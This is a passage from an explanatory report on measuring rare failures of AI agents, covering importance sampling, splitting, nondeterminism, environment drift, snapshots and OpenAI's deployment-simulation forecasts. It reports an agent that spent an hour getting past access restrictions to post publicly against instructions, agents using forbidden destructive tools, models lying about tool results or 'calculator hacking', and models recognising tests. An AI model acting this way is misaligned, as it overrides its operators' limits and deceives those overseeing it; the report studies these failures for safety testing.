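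### What changes when the model acts in an environment

The probability of an agent's run is the product of the model's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The altered model has different probabilities for the actions, but the database responds to a given command in the same way whichever model sent it. The environment's probabilities therefore appear in both *P* and *Q* and cancel, which leaves

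*P*(run)/*Q*(run) = ∏ *P*(action | history)/*Q*(action | history),

with one factor for each step. The tester never needs to know how likely the engineer was to give a vague reply. Angell and colleagues propose the same formula for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the environment, but leave testing it to future work.

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them, but the tester still has to run the altered agent in the environment, where its failures are real. If the agent deletes the customer table in one run out of ten, 1,000 runs will delete it about 100 times. No company could allow this on a live system. A filter that blocked the deletion at the last moment would save the table, but an agent altered to be more destructive might do other damage first. Importance sampling therefore needs a sandbox, and its estimate depends on how closely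 the sandbox matches the live system.

Altering the model also doesn't help when the rare events are in the environment. Suppose again that the agent always deletes the table after a full disk, a vague answer and a failed backup, and that these coincide in 1 run in 125,000. If the agent's choices don't influence these events, altering the model won't make them coincide more often. The tester could make the sandbox's backup fail in half of all runs instead of 1 in 50, and multiply the weight of each run where it fails by 1/25. But the probability of a backup failure no longer cancels, so the tester has to know the true rate of 1 in 50 to calculate that factor. A company may have good records of its backups, but it is much less likely to know how often its engineers give vague answers about old data.

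### Why long runs make the weights unreliable

A run's weight is a product of one ratio per action, so small differences between the models can make the weight enormous. Suppose the original model was 5% more likely than the altered model to take each of the 400 actions in a run. The run's weight is 1.05^400, or about 300 million. If one of 1,000 runs had this weight and ended in failure, the estimated probability of failure would be about 300,000, although no probability can exceed 1. Much more often, no such run occurs in the sample and the estimate is too low.

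This example assumes that all the differences go the same way. If they were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would mostly offset one another, and the weight of a typical 400-step run would be within a factor of about three of 1. A tester can't count on this, because the alteration is meant to push the agent consistently towards failure. The differences also have to be very small. If each step contains 100 tokens, a 5% difference per step is only about 0.05% per token.

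The evidence on how output length affects estimation comes from short texts. The method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* continued to work well as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, perhaps because its penalty applies at every token. For the rarest events, it needed less than a millionth as many samples as ordinary sampling at every length tested. A billing job with 400 steps of 100 tokens each would have 40,000 tokens, 800 times as many as the longest of these outputs.

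Altering the model for only part of the run can limit the problem. Angell and colleagues let the steered model write the first part of an answer and then switch back to the original, so the later tokens do not change the weight. A tester of the billing agent could alter only 20 of the 400 steps. A 5% difference in the same direction at each of those steps would produce a weight of 1.05^20, or about 2.7. However, the tester would have to know which steps matter, and a path-dependent failure may result from choices made hours apart.

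### Branching from runs that have come close

Multilevel splitting leaves the model as it is and divides the path to the failure into stages, each of them fairly common. Suppose the deletion now requires the full disk, the vague answer and the failed backup in that order, and that each has a chance of 1 in 50 once the previous one has happened. On average, a tester would need 125,000 full runs to see one deletion. With splitting, the tester would do the following:

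1. Start 150 runs and stop each one when the disk fills up or the job ends. About three will reach a full disk. Save a snapshot of each, together with the model's context.
2. Start 150 new runs from these snapshots, about 50 from each, and save the three or so in which the engineer gives a vague answer.
3. Start another 150 runs from the new snapshots and count those in which the backup fails and the agent deletes the table.

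The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get through each stage. If 3, 4 and 2 out of 150 runs get through the three stages, the estimate is 3/150 × 4/150 × 2/150, or about 1 in 140,000, which is close to the true value of 1 in 125,000. So 450 partial runs can replace the 125,000 full runs expected before a failure occurs. But 450 won't always be enough. With 150 runs per stage, the chance that at least one gets through is 95% for each stage, but only 86% for all three. About 200 runs per stage would raise the chance for all three to 95%.

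A precise estimate needs many more runs. When only about three runs get through each stage, chance can easily double or halve the result. To bring the typical error down to 10%, the tester would need at least 15,000 partial runs per stage, or 45,000 in all, compared with 12.5 million full runs by simple repetition. The real number is probably higher, because runs that branch from the same snapshot share a history and aren't fully independent. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar comparison for failures with a probability of 1 in 100,000, with about 100,000 samples for splitting and 10 million for ordinary sampling.

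Splitting avoids the problem that importance sampling has with long runs, because it has no weights that multiply over the run. It also works when the rare events happen in the environment. However, the tester must be able to save the whole environment mid-run and make 50 working copies. This is rarely possible with a live system, and the engineer can't be copied at all. The copies must also be able to develop differently. If the backup is going to fail because of a setting that was already wrong in the snapshot, it will fail in all 50 copies, and they will count as one observation.

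The tester must also know the stages in advance, or have a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. If a deletion comes from one improbable choice in a run that was going well, there is no earlier stage to save. Wang and colleagues tried to learn the score from examples. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, using the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The score measured how close each attempt came to the region where known failures lie. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true accuracy could be much worse. The estimates also relied on a correction calculated from labelled examples of real failures, which are not available for a failure that has never occurred.

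In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to three very small models, with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best alternative on two of the models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether to release an agent would probably prefer the heavier penalty, since an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous system.

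A related method branches without fixed stages. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They cut a finished story at some point, generated a new ending, and kept either the old or the new version by a rule that favoured extreme readability scores. Repeating this many times produces a collection with many unusual stories, and reweighting gives an estimate of how often the model normally writes them. In a comparison by Iterative Unalignment's developers, the method found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computation. They suggest that changing one text a piece at a time rarely leads to very different ways of producing the event. For an agent, every cut would need a snapshot from that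 point in the run, so the tester might have to save the environment after each of the 400 steps.

### What the experiments have covered

None of the experiments described above involved an agent using real tools.

| Study | Method | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Extrapolation | Answered dangerous requests; chose between two described actions |
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling | Gave single answers to requests |
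| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Importance sampling | Wrote up to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Importance sampling and extrapolation | Completed expressions and short functions |
| Wang and colleagues | Splitting | Classified images of digits and jailbreak attempts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting | Predicted one token |
| Dorman and colleagues | Repeated cutting and rewriting | Continued children's stories |

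The test by Jones and colleagues that comes closest to an agent's work used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation. The model picked an action from a written description, and its choice had no consequences. The researchers caution that such answers may not match what a model does when it has more freedom.

Cost is one reason for the gap. To check an estimate, researchers need to know the true failure rate, and measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million ordinary runs. Those would cost $200 million at $20 a run, but about $50,000 at the half a cent per run that Khanal and colleagues paid for their cheap agents. Researchers could therefore afford to try these methods on short tasks using agents with real tools. Khanal and colleagues' runs stopped at 70 steps, though, so success at that length wouldn't show that the importance weights remain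 usable over 400 steps.

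## Why can a run in a live environment not simply be repeated?

Suppose a company ran the billing job on its live systems on Friday and tries to run it again on Monday. The model makes random choices, so the agent may take a different route. The environment has also changed over the weekend, because customers have placed orders and engineers have updated programs. Friday's run left its own changes behind too, such as the deleted table. Randomness in the model is the smallest of these obstacles, because measuring how often a failure happens doesn't require identical runs. Changes in the environment are harder to handle, and some of the changes an agent makes are impossible to reverse fully.

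### Chance inside the model

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

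The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Exactly the same batch would give the same answer, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests.

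Other users' requests can affect mixture-of-experts models more directly. These models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check a model's outputs, points out that experts can have limited capacity, so which experts process one user's token can depend on the other tokens in the batch.

Engineers can remove much of this randomness, but the model then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can also affect users who don't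 need identical answers. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of a server's 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Even with a fixed order for each batch size, rounding can vary because servers also cut long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each, comparing the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations always produced identical scores, but with Gemma3-4B, all four sometimes produced different ones. These differences don't always change the chosen token. The researchers' own program gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supported this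 result with a mathematical proof that relies on some assumptions about the software and chips. The program works on only one graphics chip at a time, doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, and is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

A company that uses a model through a provider's API usually can't choose any of these settings, and the provider may change the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls sending the same prompt to such a model a month later "a new experiment". If the model's responses were saved, the recorder can instead rerun the agent's program with them, so an exact replay doesn't need a deterministic model.

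A statistical rerun doesn't need a deterministic model, and at temperature 0 such a model could hide a rare failure. If "New York City" were the harmful answer, ordinary servers would have given it eight times in 1,000, but a deterministic server that always answered "Queens, New York" would never have given it. Testers can avoid this by running the model at the temperature used in deployment, with a different random seed (the number that determines the random draws) for each run. If a run fails, they can reproduce it with the same seed, provided the environment also responds as it did before.

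### How one token changes a whole run

A model computes each token from the text so far, so two answers that differ by one word can become more different as they continue. In an agent's run, a different word can also lead to a different command, whose result affects every later action.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so someone who ran the test once could easily mistake a lucky gain of two or three points for a real improvement.

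Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores more stable. In one of these combinations, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If each task had independently had a 22.3% chance of success, the model's average, the standard deviation would have been about 1.9 points. The scores therefore seem to have varied almost as much as they would if every task's outcome were random, though ten repetitions give only a rough estimate.

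Runs of the same task usually differed within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview with one of the harnesses, the median first difference came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a tool for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and later broke the program by putting its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The difference in wording may not have decided the outcome, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points.

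Runs of the same task can take different steps and still involve similar amounts of work. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recorded agents at work and then ran the same tasks again. The new runs scored only 0.20 to 0.30 on how well their sequence of tools matched the recording, while replays that forced the agent to use the recorded tools scored 0.87 to 0.90. But the median new run put only 1% to 16% more load on the server than the original. A tester measuring how often something happens can accept runs that take different steps, as long as each sequence of steps remains as likely as it was before.

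### How quickly live environments change

Researchers often test web agents on the same tasks for years, so their results show how quickly websites change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of jobs on real websites, expired within a year. *Back to Basics* (2026) reviewed the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, another test on live websites, and removed 107, including 48 judged impossible and 16 with outdated wording. One agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining tasks. That gap is larger than any that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repetitions of their programming test.

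Testers also disagree about which tasks have stopped working. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the developers of one web agent excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another group rewrote many tasks in ways that made them easier. Two agents' WebVoyager scores can therefore be based on different tasks.

Sometimes the task still works but the right answer has changed. *WebFovea* (2026) tested 100 tasks on live sites and found 13 where the stored answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The sites for 16 tasks were unreachable from the network used, and a few tasks may belong to both groups.

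These problems are fairly easy to notice, but it is harder to tell when a tool works normally and returns something new. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They sent the requests from 246 recorded runs to the live servers again, without a model. Of the 938 requests that went through, 67% returned a different result than before. Only 0.4% failed because the tool's interface had changed or the data had disappeared. Another 320 requests failed for unknown reasons, so the true share of broken tools could be as high as 26%.

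| Type of server | Completed requests | Same result as before |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| All types, including others | 938 | 33% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the law servers, which received almost half of the requests. Many of the differences, such as a new article at the bottom of a list of search results, would not affect an agent. However, small changes can add up over a long run. If each request had an independent 90% chance of returning the same result as before, a run with 50 requests would have only a 0.5% chance of all 50 results matching. The real chance could be higher, because changes tend to affect the same servers repeatedly.

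Recording software versions isn't enough to make a run repeatable, because a tool's responses can change while its recorded version stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different responses than at the start, though every server's recorded version was unchanged. Another tool's response changed because of a change on the researchers' own computer.

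Some changes in a live environment don't prevent a tester from estimating the average risk over repeated runs. For example, if prices go up and down around a stable average, runs on different days sample those movements. But if the company makes a lasting change, such as replacing its database program halfway through the test, the results from the first half describe a system that no longer exists.

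Repeating a run can change how a website responds. *Back to Basics* found that websites showed more bot checks when they received more requests from the same address. One of its tests therefore ran only one agent at a time on each site, with a two-minute wait between runs. For 300,000 runs on one site, the waiting alone would take more than a year.

Running many copies of the agent at once shortens the test, but the tester then sees the environment over a shorter period. If the dangerous situation arises only on the day when the company closes its quarterly accounts, a test that ten thousand copies finish in two weeks has about a one in seven chance of including that day. If the test misses that day, the tester learns nothing about what the agent does then, even from 300,000 runs without a failure.

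### What a snapshot saves and what it leaves out

A snapshot stops this drift in the parts of the environment that the company controls. Agents often work in a container, which packages programs with the files they need, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. A saved container usually includes the files and installed programs but not what the programs were doing at the time. A snapshot of a virtual machine can also include its memory, so a half-finished test can continue from where it stopped.

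| Part of the billing job | Can a snapshot restore it? |
|---|---|
| Source files, installed programs and a local database | Yes |
| Programs that were still running | Yes, if the snapshot includes memory |
| Logins to outside services | Only while the service still accepts them |
| The payment provider's records | No |
| Emails that customers have received | No |
| The engineer's memory of the question | No |

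Frequent snapshots can take up a lot of storage. Saving a full copy of a virtual machine's 16 gigabytes of memory after each of 400 steps would take 6.4 terabytes. Many systems save only what has changed since the last copy, which usually takes much less space.

Restoring only part of the environment can create failures that couldn't have happened in the original run. Suppose the agent refunds 40 customers at step 250, and the company then restores a snapshot from step 200. The company's database now shows the refunds as unpaid, but the payment provider has already sent the money. If the agent continues from there, it could refund all 40 customers twice. A tester might count this as the agent's mistake, although the partial restore caused it.

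The solution is to include more of the environment in the snapshot. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the whole environment to the same state before every run. Results still varied widely, and on one task the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another. Because every run started from the same state, these differences came from the agent, which is what a statistical rerun requires.

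When nobody saved a snapshot, engineers can sometimes rebuild the environment from the record of a run. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method in which an AI agent reconstructs a programmer's workspace by repeating the recorded commands and correcting the files when the results differ. A second agent compares the results with the recorded ones and gives a score of 1 if they all match. But a perfect score covers only what the original agent looked at. If the billing agent never opened the backup folder, its record won't include what the folder contained, and a new run that opens it may find different contents from the original.

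Recorded responses have the same limitation. Kamiński and colleagues use them to compare models under the same conditions. If an agent makes a request unlike any in the recording, it gets an error, even if the live server would have answered. The comparison could therefore miss a rare failure that would occur only after such a request.

### When a run changes the world outside

OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that one of its agents had posted its work on a public website against instructions. The model behind the agent could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI was testing it internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and called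 the method PowerCool.

OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only on Slack, an internal chat service. But the competition's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as a pull request (a proposed change to a project). The agent followed the competition's instructions. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions that should have blocked outside access, then submitted pull request 287. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

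OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six later record submissions cite it, with results from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. One of the six came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the pull request and used its ideas while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same competition.

Nobody could now repeat the original run on the live site. OpenAI could copy the project's code as it was before the post, but it couldn't make the participants forget PowerCool or remove the method from their later work. A new agent with access to the site could read the solution there instead of working it out. The post also affected another company's test, because Opus 4.7's result depended partly on what OpenAI's agent had published.

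Measuring how often the agent would do this on the live site would make things worse, because each failure would add another public post. Later agents could read those posts, so the runs would no longer be independent. OpenAI later tested new safeguards in reconstructed environments and warned that the agent might not repeat the same action there.

In this case, the post probably did little harm and may even have helped the other participants. But if an agent published customer records or a password, people could copy them just as quickly, and closing the post wouldn't delete the copies.

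### How common irreversible actions are

Irreversible actions seem uncommon in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. About 8,000 of these (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most actions were low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

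These figures are approximate. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying data themselves because of privacy rules. They also couldn't separate real use from tests, and some of the most dangerous-looking calls were probably tests. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work may have changed since then.

Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, many runs can contain one. If 0.8% of the billing agent's actions were irreversible and they were spread evenly, a 400-step run would contain about three on average, and 96% of runs would contain at least one. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, though. An agent that answers customers may send an email every few steps, while one that edits code may finish a long job without doing anything irreversible.

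Irreversible actions can also account for most of the harm, even when they are rare. Suppose 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, and the agent makes a mistake in one action out of 10,000, whether or not the action is reversible. A reversible mistake costs $10 to fix, and an irreversible one causes $10,000 of damage. In a million actions, the agent would make on average about 99 reversible mistakes, costing $992, and 0.8 irreversible ones, costing $8,000. The irreversible mistakes would cause 89% of the damage. They would cause more than half whenever an irreversible mistake cost over 124 times as much as a reversible one. The share would be lower if agents or the people supervising them took more care with irreversible actions.

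Agents sometimes use destructive tools even when the task forbids it. In 8,496 of Kamiński and colleagues' runs, the agent had a tool that could cause a forbidden result, such as changing the wrong data. It used such a tool in 75 of those runs (0.9%). The agents were working with recorded responses, so they did no damage. Testers can therefore count attempts at harmful actions without letting the actions happen.

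Companies can also make some actions reversible. With a good backup, it would take a few hours to restore the customer data that the billing agent deleted. If the company held outgoing emails for an hour, an engineer could cancel a mistaken message. But these measures work only for actions that the company expects and controls. A delay on the billing system's emails wouldn't stop an agent that found another way to contact customers.

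### Work that can be copied

Much of what agents do can easily be repeated in a copied environment. In Anthropic's data, almost half of all tool calls were for software engineering, and a coding agent can often work offline in a container that holds everything it needs. A tester can make thousands of copies of the container, run an agent in each and delete them afterwards. The run can then be repeated without interference from earlier runs or changes in the outside world, although each repetition still takes time and money.

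Containers also preserve conditions fairly well over time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated 1,929 stored evaluations of coding agents' work six times each, half of them with much less computing power. All 11,574 runs finished, taking about 21 seconds on average. The usual result differed from the original in 23 cases (1.19%), which came from four tasks. In each of these cases, all six new results differed from the original, which suggests that something in the setup had changed. The new runs applied stored tests to finished code, so they show that the containers were stable but not whether an agent would make the same choices again.

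Some software engineering changes systems outside a container. Anthropic's riskier groups of actions included installing bug fixes on live web applications, which is also the last part of the billing job. The NanoGPT speedrun consists mainly of writing code and training a small model, which a tester could easily repeat. It became impossible to repeat only when the agent posted its result publicly. OpenAI could have put a private copy of the public project inside the sandbox, run the task many times, and counted how often the agent tried to submit its work to the copy, without publishing anything.

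## Can one rerun a single decision from the record of a real run?

A company that kept the agent's context, including everything the agent had read from live systems, can give the same text to the same model again even if it can't copy those systems. Prefix resampling gives the model the record of a run up to some step, called the prefix, and samples the next action thousands of times without executing any of the commands.

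The saved context has to match the model's input at that decision exactly. If the harness had replaced the first 200 steps with a summary to save space, the tester needs that summary, because the full log would include details that were no longer in the model's context.

At the illustrative prices used earlier, 10,000 samples cost $100, while 10,000 full billing jobs cost $200,000. A record of several hundred steps takes more computation to process than a short question, so the actual price per sample may be higher. But a server can process the record once and reuse the result for every sample.

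### What four deletions in 10,000 samples mean

Suppose the billing agent finds a database that looks like leftover test data, and the company has the record up to that moment. A tester samples the next action 10,000 times, and four of the samples delete the database, so the estimated chance of a deletion at this point is 1 in 2,500. With only four deletions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,000. Taking 250,000 samples would reduce the typical error to about 10% of the estimate and cost $2,500.

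The estimate applies to one history. The chance that the whole job ends in a deletion is

*p* = Σ *P*(the run reaches history *h*) × *P*(the next action is the deletion | *h*),

where the sum covers every history that a run could reach without having deleted the database already. Resampling measures the second factor for a single *h*. If 1 run in 40 reaches a point like this one, and the agent never deletes the database anywhere else, the failure rate for the job is 1 in 100,000. If only 1 run in 4,000 gets there, the rate is 1 in 10 million. The four deletions are equally consistent with both.

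A tester can cover the first factor too by sampling moments at random from many records of real runs instead of one. Common histories then appear often and unusual ones seldom, as they do in use. In the constant-hazard example, a tester using saved records would not need 10,000 environments or centuries of running time, but would still need about 120 million actions and as many model calls as with full runs. Testing takes far fewer calls when the tester already knows which few moments are dangerous.

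The records also have to include a run in which the conditions for the failure occurred. Suppose the deletion requires the full disk, the vague answer and the failed backup. These coincide in 1 run in 125,000, so a collection of 1,000 saved runs has a 0.8% chance of including at least one such case. Without one, the tester could resample every saved step a million times and never see the deletion.

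Sampling one action also leaves out what happens next. If the agent would list the database's contents first and delete it one step later, the tester would count the sample as harmless. If the agent runs a cleanup script, the tester has to read the script to know what it would have done. Some of the four deletions might also have failed because the database refused the command. The method only counts attempts at a single step. Following the agent any further requires something to return results for its commands.

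### Forecasts from a million past conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes one sample from each of a great many records, in order to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
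2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a language model check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and all conversations with attached files, so the main results concern ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned.

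The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes, and both corrections helped the competing methods. The team made all its predictions for earlier models in retrospect.

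Knowing whether a behaviour will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Over three launches and nine kinds of forbidden content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses were ties, because neither the older nor the newer model had failed any of the prompts about extremism. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each was right in seven of nine. The simulation's advantage therefore comes from the larger changes, and nine of those 13 cases are from launches that the team analysed in retrospect.

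Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Selected forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied.

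| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

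On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 scored no better than assuming that it would behave like GPT-5.2, so the results didn't support the team's main registered hypothesis. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight. These cases matter most, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and so can't tell which forecasts to trust more.

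OpenAI also hasn't been able to repeat the check for the next model. In the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation too much since making its forecasts for GPT-5.5 to compare them fairly with the real rates.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had one success. The researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found that behaviour. However, they ran the audit retrospectively, and calculator hacking was the model's most frequent misaligned behaviour, so the result gives little indication of how likely the audit is to find something rare.

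### How rare a failure the forecasts can measure

OpenAI puts the lower limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 simulated replies would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more cases. For their check of GPT-5.4 after release, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations, which gave a threshold of about 1 in 35,000. They add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. For failures that rare, they suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it, but they haven't tried this.

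These are rates per reply, and an agent takes many actions in one job. A 1 in 200,000 chance of harm is about the smallest the method can measure for one action, but if each of the billing agent's 400 actions had that chance, about one job in 500 would go wrong, which would be alarming.

### Whether the model can tell

Deployment Simulation should reduce evaluation awareness, because real users wrote the messages. The researchers measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2, comparing real conversations and simulated ones with six groups of traditional tests. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

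| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the record, judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

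Most of the traditional tests were recognizable as tests from their format, for example because they posed exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations had no such signs, and on the first measure they were almost indistinguishable from real use.

On the other two measures, GPT-5.2 showed less awareness of being tested in the simulation than in real use. One participant in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thinks that models suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this explains the lower awareness in simulations without simulated tools. If so, those simulations lacked some of the mishaps that can lead an agent into a rare failure.

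The comparison also had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, are somewhat reassuring. The model very rarely reasoned about grading or monitoring in simulations, some of which began with an older model's records.

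The result may not hold for the newest models. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, mentions of being tested appear much more often in GPT-6 Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's output also includes less of its reasoning than that of earlier models, so it may recognize tests more often than these mentions indicate.

### Simulating the tools

In the ChatGPT experiments, each sample ended after one reply. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, and it needs a response to each call before it can continue. Since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, Williams and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

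They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, chosen at random from those for which they had the complete code. They kept each record up to the user's last message and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, do the work from there. The model that played the tools received four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call, and a plausible variation when the call was similar;
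- a container with the code exactly as it was at the time, in which it could really execute any command that didn't need the network or other outside systems;
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

The simulator can also use the original run to reproduce accidents, such as a brief service outage. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

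To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the four kinds of help, and in 49.5% with all of them. The researchers had revised the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the judge had some chance to improve as well.

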